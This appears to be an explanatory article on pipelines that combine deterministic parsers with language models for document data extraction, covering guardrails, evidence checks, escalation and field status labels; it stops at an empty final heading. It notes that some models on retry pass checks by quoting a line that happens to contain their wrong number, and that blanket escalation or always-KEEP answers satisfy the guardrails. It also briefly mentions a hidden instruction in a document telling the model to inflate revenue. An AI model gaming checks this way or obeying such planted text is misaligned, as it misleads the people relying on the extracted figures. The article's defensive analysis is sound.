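# Language models inside rule-based document extraction: guardrails, field status labels and human review

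## Why put a language model behind rules when extracting data?

Document data extraction turns a document, such as an annual report, invoice, medical record or tax form, into named values that software can store and compare. For most of its history, office workers did this by reading the page and typing in the values. Programs with fixed rules later took over part of the work, and large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now do much of it from a written instruction.

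Some systems use fixed rules to extract values and only allow the language model to check the result or fill a gap, under conditions that ordinary code enforces. This order looks backwards because the language model copes far better with unfamiliar pages. The argument for it is based on how each technology fails.

### From a page to a value

A *field* is one named item that the system must find, such as total assets or date of birth. A *schema* lists the fields for one type of document and gives each a name, a type (text, number, true or false) and a description. Under the definition in *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), one invoice schema covers invoices from every vendor, however different they look, and the system must return null, the marker for "no value", for any field that has no answer in the document. The output is usually JSON, a plain-text format of nested names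 and values.

If the document is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) first turns the picture of the page into text. A *deterministic parser* then extracts values by fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. A typical rule might be to find the row labelled "Total assets" and take the number under the most recent year.

The difficulty of extracting data depends heavily on the document's format. US companies must file their financial statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Inline XBRL, a format that both people and machines can read. Each number has a tag, and according to the SEC's *Inline XBRL*, users can click on a tagged number to see its definition and reporting period. A PDF mostly records where to draw characters on a page, so it may not contain anything that links the figure 4,210 to the row "Inventories" or the column "2025".

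*FinReporting* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles both XBRL filings from the US and Japan and PDF annual reports from China. With XBRL, the parser mainly has to choose between tagged facts, such as consolidated and parent-company figures, or full-year and shorter-period figures. With PDFs, it has to find the right pages, rebuild the tables and pick the right column. The system filled 96% of eighteen core items for US companies, 84% for Japanese ones and 63% for Chinese ones. However, *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024) notes a high error rate in XBRL filing, so a parser can copy a tagged figure correctly and still reproduce the company's mistake.

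### How parsers and models go wrong

When a label has changed or the layout is new, a parser's rule may find nothing, which leaves a gap that is easy to see. It is worse when a rule finds the wrong value, because it returns a number that looks like any other. Tables cause many of these errors. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang and colleagues list the layouts that cause problems for extraction systems of all kinds: a merged header attaches values to the wrong column, a table that runs over a page break loses its second half, and a table packed into one cell comes back as a single string.

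Extraction can go wrong before any rule runs. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes three choices that any program makes when it pulls text out of an Office file: which parts to include, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and how to order text that the page arranges in two dimensions. A spreadsheet cell may store 0.0525 and show 5.25%, and both readings are defensible. Vocabulary is the difficulty with running prose. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a project on criminal-court opinions, found that it is hardly possible to list all the wordings a rule would need.

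One advantage of a parser is that its mistakes repeat. It extracts the same wrong column every time it processes a given layout, so an engineer who finds the fault once can fix it for every document of that kind.

Language models need no new rule for a new layout, and they handle varied wording well. Their typical failures are different. On dense forms, the characteristic one in *ExtractBench* is a made-up value for a field that is actually blank. On long documents, models that answer in a single pass tend to stop early. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over fifty, and the long-document failures came mostly from dropped records, not misread ones. (The score is F1, which counts both wrong values and missed ones. The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, a company whose own product ranked first in it.)

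### What a JSON schema guarantees

Early users of language models for extraction struggled even to get clean JSON. In *PromptPort*, Kotte (2026) ran six small open models on 37,346 short descriptions of photographs and classified the outputs that a strict parser rejected. The most common problem, at 35–45% of rejections, was valid JSON wrapped in code-block markers. In another 20–30%, the JSON was surrounded by conversational text. Fixed clean-up rules raised the best single model's F1 from 0.685 to 0.745 without changing the model.

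The more thorough cure is *constrained decoding*. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability p(t) to every token t in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding works out the set A of tokens that can still lead to output that fits the schema, blocks everything else, and rescales what remains:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summing over all u in A, if t is in A; otherwise p′(t) = 0.

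The set A depends on the schema and the text written so far, not on the source document. The constraint therefore ensures that a field with the type "number" holds a number, but not that the number is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, calls this worrying case "wrong answer, valid schema". If the schema requires a number and doesn't allow null, the model also has no valid way to report a blank. Providers' promises are likewise about form. For example, Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) offers responses that "guarantee adherence to a specific schema".

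Researchers disagree on whether the constraint also makes answers worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured a loss of 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that the constraint does no harm as long as the prompt and the expected output format stay the same. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with that proof unless the grammar changed the expected output format. It makes sense for someone building a pipeline to measure the intended model's accuracy with and without the constraint.

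### Valid output, wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured form and content separately for 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return JSON. The test had 5,000 items from Wikipedia passages, 209 from OCR text of PDFs and 115 from meeting transcripts. A value counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. These are some of the results on the Wikipedia text:

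| Model | Output fits the schema | Values exactly right | Whole record exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 79.5% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3% | 82.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.4% | 82.8% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

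Singh and colleagues say that models with over 97% schema compliance got 17–31% of values wrong. Their results support 17–25%, because the 31% comes from GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance was far below 97%. On the OCR text the best model got 67.2% of values right, and on the meeting transcripts 23.7%.

These figures overstate the real error rate, possibly by a lot. Exact matching marks "United States" wrong where the reference has "American", and does the same to a correct list in a different order. A softer score that gives credit for shared words puts GPT-5.4 at 88.7%. The test also ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off wherever possible, and its makers sell one of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta. But some of the errors are real, such as a model returning "25 to 35" for a product's target age when the meeting transcript gave 15 to 35 years.

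Newer models have barely changed this score. On Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, an undated update with 29 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on text with 84.5%. Across all three kinds of source, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 82.0%, GPT-5.5 79.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%, again mostly without reasoning.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested how errors change when software enforces the schema. It used 995 synthetic office emails, such as sick notes and equipment loans, and 22 open models from the Qwen3, Phi, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 families, plus GPT-4o for reference. In one condition, the prompt contained the schema and an example. In another, the software running the model also enforced the schema. Summed over all models, enforcement cut outright failures from 1,597 to 18 and missing keys or values from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong values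 and surplus keys rose from 14,171 to 20,652.

Part of that rise comes from how values are counted, because an output that fails to parse has no values to count. But the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 got 433 emails entirely right without enforcement and only 364 with it. GPT-4o made at least one error on 473 emails without enforcement and on 555 with it. Only the smallest DeepSeek model clearly gained. Its faulty outputs fell from 790 to 605, and missing keys, which had affected 37% of them, disappeared. Almost all the remaining errors were wrong values. In a smaller check of the same kind, Singh and colleagues tested three newer models on the meeting transcripts, and enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Enforcement may therefore help or hurt a little, but it doesn't close the gap.

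The strongest current systems, which reason, run code and go back to the page, do much better than these scores suggest. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many extractors now score above 95% on most older benchmarks. Its own test, published in November 2026 and also from LlamaIndex, has 100 deliberately difficult synthetic documents. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on values and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.1%. But Astra got only 59 documents entirely right, at about 95 US cents a page, and Opus got 61, at about 41 cents a page.

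The errors in that test are clustered. One group of 12 documents requires totals under special conditions, with about 34 values per document, and Astra scored 89.3% on it. If errors were independent, about 2% of those documents would be entirely correct (0.893 to the power of 34), but 8 of the 12 were. A system that fails here has often misread one rule that affects many values. In one broadcasting report, overlooking a cap on a single row makes 21 of 35 values wrong. Totals based on the same mistake can still agree, so simple arithmetic checks may well pass.

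### Loud failures and silent ones

A *silent error* is a wrong value that nothing in the pipeline has flagged. By contrast, software immediately detects broken JSON, a missing key or an empty field, and fixing it takes a retry or a minute of someone's time.

Suppose 2% of fields are wrong. If the pipeline flags exactly those, a reviewer opens one field per error. If it flags none, the reviewer has to check fifty fields against the source, on average, to find one error, and the automation has saved very little. Most organisations won't do that, so wrong values go through, and someone discovers them later or never. In *FinReporting*, Zhang and colleagues worry that misaligned figures will stay hidden and flow into investors' quantitative models. A wrong drug dose or payment can do harm long before anyone checks it against the source. In such settings, it can be reasonable to accept many more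 visible gaps to get somewhat fewer unflagged errors.

Schema enforcement removes obvious failures but leaves errors that are hard to notice, and sometimes adds a few. Parsers also produce such errors when a rule picks the wrong column. But when a parser finds nothing, it leaves a gap, whereas a model may return a plausible value.

### Dividing the work

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a team whose prototype turned industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew and compliance staff. The team gave the model the whole log in one prompt and asked for the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, because each had at least one required section missing or empty. Readers found the summaries fine, even though an incoming crew could have received one that listed no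 events from a shift with many.

The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the input. More than half of the values did. These were timestamps, record numbers, severity levels and the operator's descriptions. In the rebuilt version, code copies those fields, and the model only sorts records into sections and makes judgements, such as what type of event a record describes. If the model returns its own version of a copied field, the code ignores it and logs the discrepancy.

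Compliance rose to 47%, then 73%, then 100%. The later gains came from code that writes an explicit "nothing found" entry where the operator had logged nothing, so the 100% means only that every section has content. The team did not measure whether the model's judgements are true, and the evaluation used 15 synthetic logs and models that Microsoft does not name. The copied fields are the most reliable part of the result, since they match the source by construction.

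More commonly, the model extracts the data and rules check it. In *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026), the model sometimes misplaced a decimal point and gave a layer width of 3.8 as 0.38. Code checked that each value was within an allowed range and that related lists had equal lengths, then sent violations back to the model with an explanation. This catches errors that break a rule, but a width of 3.6 in place of 3.8 would pass. The court-opinion project used an *evidence check*, in which code tests whether the model's passage occurs in the source. The project reports that this eliminated invented text, though a genuine passage can still be the wrong one.

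A model can also write the extraction rules beforehand, so that no model is needed during extraction itself. People can read such rules, and they run the same way each time. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote Python rules that extract numbers for a calculator from written notes. On 1,120 test values, its rules scored an F1 of 93.7%, against 95.3% for a reference set of rules built with the much stronger Claude Fable 5.1. Flash-Lite's rules missed 8.6% of the values, and about 4% of the values they returned were wrong, so most of their failures were missing values.

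In the arrangement described at the start of this section, rules extract the values and a model repairs or checks them. *FinReporting* uses this arrangement. Its parser produces every value first, and the model may only keep the value, replace it if it has evidence, or pass it to a person. Most values therefore never depend on a model's output. However, someone has to write and maintain the parser, and it leaves many gaps where layouts vary as much as they do in the Chinese PDFs.

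How to divide work between a model and fixed rules depends partly on which models are available at the time. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes a project in which engineers used models to migrate old software and switched midway from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They dropped some fixed preprocessing that had made up for weaker models, but they also moved one classification task from the model to a lookup table. Their rule was to expand the model's role in generating changes but never in verifying them. A pipeline that uses a model to check a parser goes against that rule, so its safety depends on the code that checks the model.

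## How is the model limited to keeping, repairing or escalating a value?

A model that checks a parser's output can approve a wrong value or replace a right one. To limit these errors, some pipelines use a *confined model*, a language model that may only choose from a fixed list of actions on a value. Ordinary code then tests the choice against *guardrails*, conditions that the model's output must meet before it takes effect. Guardrails are fairly good at preventing bad replacements but much less effective against bad approvals.

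### FinReporting's three layers

Zhang and colleagues divide *FinReporting* into three layers: fixed rules, a language model that checks the result, and human review.

The rule layer fetches the annual report and finds the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement. It records where each statement begins and ends and which period it covers. The rules then extract the values and give each field a *status label*, a code such as OK, MISSING or PARSE_ERROR that records how extraction went. Finally, they map the items, which have different names in the three countries, onto one common list.

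In the model layer, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiment) looks at the output of each stage and gives one of three answers. KEEP retains the parser's value. REPAIR replaces it with another value, and the model must cite evidence for that value. NEED_REVIEW leaves the decision to a person.

Human reviewers see only the fields marked NEED_REVIEW and those with large discrepancies. Each field comes with the evidence and the log of earlier decisions.

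### The decision rule

A *repair* replaces a missing or failed parser value with one that the model proposes and the guardrails accept. Zhang and colleagues set three conditions. The field must be repairable, which typically means that its label is MISSING or PARSE_ERROR. The evidence must be in the filing, and the proposed value must agree with that evidence. They state these conditions in prose, so the text search in the following pseudocode is only one way to test the evidence:

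```
answer = ask_model(field, parser_value, status, filing)

if answer.action is KEEP:
    result = parser_value

else if answer.action is REPAIR
        and status is MISSING or PARSE_ERROR
        and answer.quotation occurs in filing
        and answer.value occurs in answer.quotation:
    result = answer.value

else:
    result = NEED_REVIEW
```

The final branch catches everything the other two don't accept, including broken replies, invented quotations and failures the programmer never thought of.

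Because the model can only keep, repair or escalate a value, it can't add a field, change a status label or alter a neighbouring value. This also limits the damage from text aimed at the model, such as a hidden instruction in a document to report higher revenue. But the model can still choose the wrong action from the three. KEEP is the weak point because it needs no evidence, so a model that answered KEEP for every field would never violate a guardrail.

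### Wrong values marked OK

A parser can return a wrong value and mark it OK because its rule found something. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for document parsing, lists several errors that cause this. For example, the lowest header row of a table shifts one column to the right, a column heading reads 2022 where the page has 2023, or a negative amount loses its parentheses and becomes positive.

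Under the rule above, the model can't correct such a value. If it detects the error and outputs REPAIR, the status condition fails and the field goes to a person. If it misses the error, it outputs KEEP and the wrong value goes through as a silent error.

Forbidding the model from making some corrections guards against *over-correction*, which means changing a value that was already right. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 fields carry the label OK and 20 of them are wrong, and that the model spots half of the wrong values and mistakenly objects to 1% of the right ones. If the model could overwrite these values, it would fix at most 10 errors and create about 10 new ones. If it can only escalate them, a person checks about 20 fields and finds 10 errors. Overwriting would work better with a model that almost never objects to a right value. But right values usually far outnumber wrong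 ones, so even a low rate of over-correction can cancel the benefit.

### Narrower roles for the model

FinReporting lets the model put a new number into the record. Some other systems don't allow this at the checking stage.

In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that compares medical bills with the doctor's notes. They tested it on a small synthetic fee catalogue modelled on the German one. Program code handles every question that depends only on structured data. It finds the edition of the catalogue that applied on the treatment date, looks up each billed code, compares the quantity with the permitted maximum and checks whether two billing codes exclude each other.

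For each billed item, the model judges only whether the notes support it. It sees the notes, the item's code and quantity, and the catalogue's description and requirements. The software withholds the item's identifier and the catalogue version and attaches the verdict to them itself, so the model can't assign its verdict to a different item or a different year's rules.

The model must return one of three verdicts: the notes support the item, they contradict it, or a required detail is missing. The first two need a verbatim quotation from the notes. If there is none, the code replaces the verdict with DECISION_BASIS_INCOMPLETE, a label that the model itself may not use.

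The code then derives the result for the whole bill. Every finding implies one of four outcomes, and the code takes the first of these that occurs:

1. NOT_SUPPORTED (a contradiction or a broken rule)
2. NOT_EVALUABLE (no applicable rule, a failed model call or a missing quotation)
3. INSUFFICIENT_DOCUMENTATION (a required detail is missing)
4. SUPPORTED

A failed model call therefore never counts as support, although the bill may still be NOT_SUPPORTED if another item breaks a rule. One test case shows why it helps to derive the outcome in code. The bill contained a documented wound treatment and the code I1, which isn't in the catalogue. When Qwen3-14B got the whole task in a single prompt, its output noted that I1 had no applicable rule but still labelled the bill SUPPORTED. When code applied the fixed order, the missing rule led to NOT_EVALUABLE.

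This design prevents the model from approving a bill that breaks a coded rule, but the model can still approve a bill based on an irrelevant quotation. The model doesn't need a quotation to mark a detail as missing, because there is no text to quote. Marking a detail as missing by mistake can only hold up a bill, not cause its approval.

*CLAIRE* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) restricts corrections even further. The system fills in healthcare administrative forms from structured records. Its Error Corrector can only reformat a value by a fixed rule, such as putting a provider's identification number into the required ten-digit form, or use a corrected value that the record already contains. A validator then checks the form again, and anything still unresolved goes to staff.

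This rules out invented corrections. A wrong correction that someone had already entered in the record would still pass if its format were valid. CLAIRE is also weak evidence about confined models, because fixed rules determined every action in the main benchmark, whatever the small Qwen model returned.

Yu, Stanley Paul and Mayer (2026), in *DynaContext*, extract the specifications of electronic components from descriptions such as "RES-SM, 1.00K, 1/10W, 0.5%, 0402". How much the model may do depends on the available evidence:

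- If the company's own database contains the exact part number, the code copies the whole record and doesn't call the extraction model.
- If an outside parts service or an official datasheet confirms the part number, the code keeps the verified values and the model fills in only the missing fields.
- If neither source has the part, the model extracts all fields from the description.

A model acting as a judge then checks the finished record. It can approve the record, reject it or request review, but it can't add or change a value. Automatic acceptance requires the judge's approval, verified sources and a record that passes fixed validation rules. A person must review the record if validation fails, the judge objects, important fields are still empty, sources conflict or the values depend only on weak evidence from the description.

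The judge can therefore miss an error but can't introduce one. The extraction model can introduce errors, particularly when it has only the description. An error in the company's database can also carry over into the result, because the code reuses the database record unchanged.

### What the evidence check tests

In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) divide the evidence check into two tests: whether the quotation occurs in the source and whether the value occurs in the quotation. Their software stores both results as data, and rules, rather than the model's stated confidence, then decide whether to accept the value.

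The check can remove a lot of unsupported output. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) used it on an encyclopedia of plants and animals. The model proposed about 6.8 million values, and the filter rejected about 1.0 million of them (15%) because their quotations were not in the text. However, Wang also reports that among stored records with a quotation, only about 90% match the source exactly. That figure should be close to 100% if the filter worked as described. Perhaps the filter was looser than the written rule, or the source text changed afterwards. Either way, the quotation check is worth repeating on the stored data.

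A genuine quotation may be irrelevant to the value. The billing prototype accepts any quotation that contains at least one letter or digit, so a single matching character can pass, as Hölter and colleagues acknowledge. A minimum length would exclude single characters but not long, irrelevant passages.

In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that reads test records and extracts settings for a calculation. The records limit the satellite's response to 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity) but don't give a threshold for aborting the test. Qwen-plus, one of the two models, reported 65 g as that threshold. The general quotation check accepted the value because the model's supporting quotation was genuine and contained "65 g". The team needed a field-specific rule, requiring wording about an abort, to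 remove the value.

The same kind of mistake occurs with correct values. *TASCopilot* (2026), an assistant for neutron-scattering research, includes a human check of 59 extracted facts. None had a wrong value, but two were in the wrong field. One was an abbreviation that the system had stored as a material's composition.

Quotation checks also miss omissions. When Wu and colleagues deliberately removed one vibration axis from an extracted list, the list passed the quotation check because every remaining item matched the records. Only a comparison with a second model's extraction revealed the missing axis.

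### A repair that passes both checks and is wrong

Suppose that a company's annual report for 2025 is a PDF with this cash flow statement, in millions:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Net cash from operating activities | 1,284 | 1,097 |
| Net cash from investing activities | −640 | −515 |
| Net cash from financing activities | −410 | −398 |
| Net change in cash | 234 | 184 |

The label "Net cash from operating activities" runs over two lines on the page. The parser looks for it on one line, so it fails and marks the field PARSE_ERROR. The model returns REPAIR, with a proposed value of 1,097 and the quote "Net cash from operating activities 1,284 1,097".

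The label allows the model to repair the field. The code accepts the repair because the quotation occurs in the filing and 1,097 occurs in the quotation. The pipeline then reports the 2024 figure as the figure for 2025. Before the repair, anyone could see that the value was missing. Now the error is hard to notice because the wrong figure comes with a convincing quotation.

This example is invented, but Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, found many real ones. He asked ten small open models 1,000 questions about recent filings by large US companies and required a page number and a verbatim quotation with every figure. One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line, which contains four numbers. Its answer, −2,874, passed every automatic check, but the correct figure was 3,145, from another column.

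Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers passed all the checks. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item. The best model produced 36 such answers per 1,000 questions and the worst 151. Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the checks would be no better at catching them.

### Matching the period, the column and the unit

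To stop the bad repair, the code has to identify the cell that the value came from, not just the line. It can then compare the heading of that column with the period that the field requires. In the pseudocode, this adds one condition to the REPAIR branch:

```
and period of the column containing answer.value is field.period
```

The figure 1,097 is in the column headed 2024 and the field requires 2025, so the result is NEED_REVIEW. FinReporting's rule layer already records the period of each statement, although none of the three published conditions mentions it. A strict reading of "agrees with the evidence" could include the period, but a text search doesn't check it.

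A table that compares two years puts both years near every value, so requiring "2025" to appear nearby doesn't show that a value is for 2025. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) tested a requirement of this kind in a search of three banks' annual reports for 18 figures. The search ranked the right page first for 13 of the 18, both with and without the requirement that the value, period and unit appear together. Even on the right page, the software still has to verify the cell.

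Scoring a value by its distance from the expected label doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), by Răduță, Velicu and colleagues at the software company FlowX.AI, gives an illustrative score with four parts: 0.30 for an exact match, 0.40 for being next to the correct label, 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible size. The incorrect figure 1,097 is on the correct row, but one column further from the label than the correct figure. It would score 1.00 if the search for the label covers both columns and 0.60 if it covers only the nearer one.

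Matching the period is much easier in XBRL filings because each tagged number comes with its period and unit. *VeriFin* (2026), a system for verifying financial claims, uses a number only if its period and unit match the question. For items on its prepared list of financial concepts, it then replaces the figure the model extracted with the number from the filing. This prevents the model from miscopying the number, though it can still choose the wrong item.

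A PDF has no such tags, so the code must rebuild the table and determine the columns itself. A layout that caused the parser to fail may cause the period check to fail too. In the example above only a label was split, so the columns are probably usable. If the code can't determine the column, the field should go to a person. Nandula suggests also requiring the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units, so that code can check how they relate to the figure.

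The three cash flows should also add up to the net change in cash, leaving aside exchange-rate effects. With the wrong repair, they add up to 47 (1,097 − 640 − 410), but the statement shows a net change of 234. The following table applies the checks to several possible errors in the invented example. "Column" means that the parser has read the heading as 2025.

| Error | Quotation in filing | Value in quotation | Column | Total |
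|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits swapped (1,248) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Last year's figure (1,097) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Investing figure (−640), with its own row quoted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| All four figures from 2024 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| All four figures read as thousands | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Parser swaps the year headings, all four figures from the wrong column | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

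A unit check can stop the error with thousands. Wu and colleagues require an explicit unit for each measured value and test whether it is physically plausible. In one run, a model copied accelerations in metres per second squared but labelled them as g, which made them 9.81 times too large. Several of the pipeline's checks rejected them.

Swapped headings are harder to detect because the rebuilt table is consistent with itself. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), a paper on digitising clinical trial protocols, includes instructions that warn AI agents about this. The structural checker has no access to the page, so it can't detect a table that is "internally perfect but uniformly shifted". The agent has to compare the table with an image of the page.

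A total can also fail its check when the extraction is correct. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) tested 104,408 totals that US companies had declared in their tagged annual reports. Of these, 87.7% added up exactly, and 89.8% did after allowing for rounding and for rows that break down another line. A perfect extraction would still fail about one check in ten. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also warns that the source document may be inconsistent. A failed total is a good reason to send a field to a person, but software shouldn't change a number just to make the total add up.

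### Failing towards review

*Escalation* means sending a field or document to a person instead of accepting it automatically. In all these designs, an unresolved problem leads to escalation or at least prevents automatic approval. Handschuh and colleagues describe a general version that they call Fail-Safe Union. The code collects verdicts from several sources and uses the most cautious one, counting a missing verdict as cautious. Adding a source can therefore make the result stricter but never more lenient.

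They also distinguish between a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an "unclear" judgement and a logical "unknown". This is useful because the remedies differ. A model that didn't answer in time may well answer on the next attempt, whereas an unclear judgement probably needs human review.

Wu and colleagues stop the calculation if a field it uses fails a check. If the field is only kept for the record, they flag it and let the calculation continue. They never substitute a default for a value that has no usable unit, because nobody downstream could tell the default from an extracted value.

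Asking the model to try again is cheaper than asking a person, but the model can pass the check by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. Nandula told models which check their answer had failed and let them answer once more. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed every check didn't fall for any model and rose significantly for four. Of 177 answers that Microsoft's Phi-4 retried, 16 became wrong answers that passed.

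A wider search can cause a similar problem. *AtomCite* (2026) tests software that corrects citations that point to the wrong page of a document. When the software could search one page either way, 91.8% of its corrections were right, compared with 86.9% when it could search five, because it more often chose a plausible but wrong page nearby.

Retries worked better in the satellite project. Wu and colleagues asked the model again only about the fields whose quotations had failed, and showed it only the relevant part of the records. This corrected the error in the units of acceleration. Besides having a matching quotation, each new value had to pass the checks on units, plausibility and agreement with a second model.

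Many answers that fail a check and go to review are correct. In the billing test, the quotation check overturned 21 verdicts, 19 of which had been correct. In the satellite project, the quotation rules removed 61 fields, 53 of which had been correct, often with a shortened or incomplete quotation. Both tests are small, but the pattern makes sense. As models improve, they give fewer wrong answers, but a correct answer can still be rejected for a careless quotation.

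The amount of human review also depends on how readily the model escalates values. In FinReporting's test on US filings, most models sent between 9% and 16% of fields to review, while DeepSeek-Chat sent every field. Escalating everything satisfies all the guardrails, but people must then check the entire output.

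## What does a status label on each field say?

FinReporting lets the model repair a field only if the parser has labeled it missing or unreadable. Without labels, a failed field would just be an empty cell, which is ambiguous.

An empty cell for "Inventories" can mean that the company didn't report the figure, that it reported the figure in a table the parser couldn't read, or that it holds no stock, as a consultancy might. An analyst adding up inventories across an industry could count the consultancy as zero, but counting an unreadable table as zero would make the total too low.

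### How code assigns the four labels

FinReporting uses four status labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| OK | The parser returned a value |
| MISSING | The parser found no value |
| PARSE_ERROR | The parser found something but couldn't turn it into a value |
| NOT_APPLICABLE | The item has no meaning for this company |

Zhang and colleagues call NOT_APPLICABLE "semantic", because it depends on what the item means and not on whether the filing contains words such as "N/A". Their paper doesn't include the rules that assign the labels, but a simple version could look like this:

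```
match = find_label(field.names, statement)

if match is none:
    if company is known to have no such item:
        status = NOT_APPLICABLE
    else:
        status = MISSING

else if match is partial
        or the cell for field.period is not a single number:
    status = PARSE_ERROR

else:
    status = OK
```

MISSING here means only that the search failed. If a company calls its inventories "Stock in trade" and the parser's list of names lacks that phrase, the label is MISSING even though the figure is on the page.

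NOT_APPLICABLE requires information from outside the cell. XBRL International, the body behind the XBRL format, published draft guidance in June 2026 on how regulators should write rules of this kind. In one example, a company must include a management commentary if its status in another field is "Listed". A parser can use a similar condition to decide whether an item applies. If the field the condition depends on is empty, MISSING is the safer choice. The model normally can't repair a field labelled NOT_APPLICABLE, so using that label by mistake can hide a gap permanently.

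FinReporting has a separate adapter, a component that handles one country's filings, for each of its three markets. The US and Japanese adapters mostly use OK and MISSING, probably because a tagged file either contains a fact or doesn't. The Chinese adapter, which reads PDFs, also uses PARSE_ERROR and NOT_APPLICABLE. An item that doesn't apply will therefore usually be labelled MISSING for a US company but may be labelled NOT_APPLICABLE for a Chinese one. The demo shows the number of missing fields as a quick measure of completeness, but these counts aren't comparable between countries. The test excluded banks, insurers and securities firms, whose statements have a different structure and for which NOT_APPLICABLE would probably matter most.

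### Codes for absent data in health records and XBRL

Health-record standards have a much longer list of reasons for an empty field. HL7 is an organisation that sets standards for exchanging medical data, including one called FHIR. HL7's *CodeSystem* (2019) defines 15 codes for why an expected value is absent. Here are some of them, with the closest FinReporting label:

| HL7 code | Meaning | Closest FinReporting label |
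|---|---|---|
| unknown | A value should exist, but nobody knows it | MISSING |
| temp-unknown | The value may become known later | MISSING |
| asked-declined | The source declined to answer | MISSING |
| masked | Privacy or security rules hide the value | MISSING |
| not-performed | Nobody carried out the test or measurement | MISSING |
| not-applicable | No proper value exists | NOT_APPLICABLE |
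| as-text | The information is in the record's narrative text | PARSE_ERROR or MISSING |
| error | A system or workflow failed | PARSE_ERROR |

The finer codes are useful because they call for different responses. It makes sense to check again later for a value marked temp-unknown, but not for one marked not-performed. However, HL7 warns that using "masked" may itself breach confidentiality, presumably because it reveals that information is being withheld.

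As HL7's *Extension* (2026) describes, software attaches the code to the element that lacks a value. If a patient's date of birth is missing, the record can then keep an empty element for it, with the reason.

Most of HL7's codes explain why the source has no value, whereas FinReporting's labels mostly describe what happened when the parser looked for one. A pipeline may need both kinds. If the parser correctly reads on a medical form that the patient declined to give an alcohol history, extraction succeeded even though there is no value. Labelling the field MISSING could lead a model to fill it.

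XBRL makes a simpler distinction. A company can report a number, including zero, report a fact as *nil*, or not report the fact at all. Nil comes from XML, the format underlying XBRL. Microsoft's *nil* explains that an element marked nil must be empty and that the schema must allow it. The SEC's *EDGAR XBRL Guide* (August 2024) permits nil only for a value that differs both from zero and from not reporting the fact, or for a fact that only a footnote explains. (The SEC posted a newer edition in February 2026, according to XBRL US (2026).) In the guide's example, a balance sheet has dashes next to "Commitments and Contingencies" and next to an unissued class of preferred shares, and both become nil facts. A line that doesn't appear in the filing can't become a nil fact, because the guide forbids tagging financial facts that the document doesn't contain.

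Nil doesn't give a reason, so it is closer to a flag than to HL7's list. Dashes also confuse filers. The SEC's *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure* (2024) includes the question of whether to tag a dash as "0" and refers filers to the guide's section on dashes.

A parser reading a PDF has to interpret the dash without a tag. The pseudocode above doesn't treat a dash as a number, so it labels the field PARSE_ERROR. If the model then proposes replacing the dash with 0, the text search from the previous section will normally reject the change, because the quoted line contains a dash and no 0. The field then goes to a person. This is safe, but financial statements can contain dozens of dashes, so a separate rule and label for them would be better.

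### Status, belief and next step

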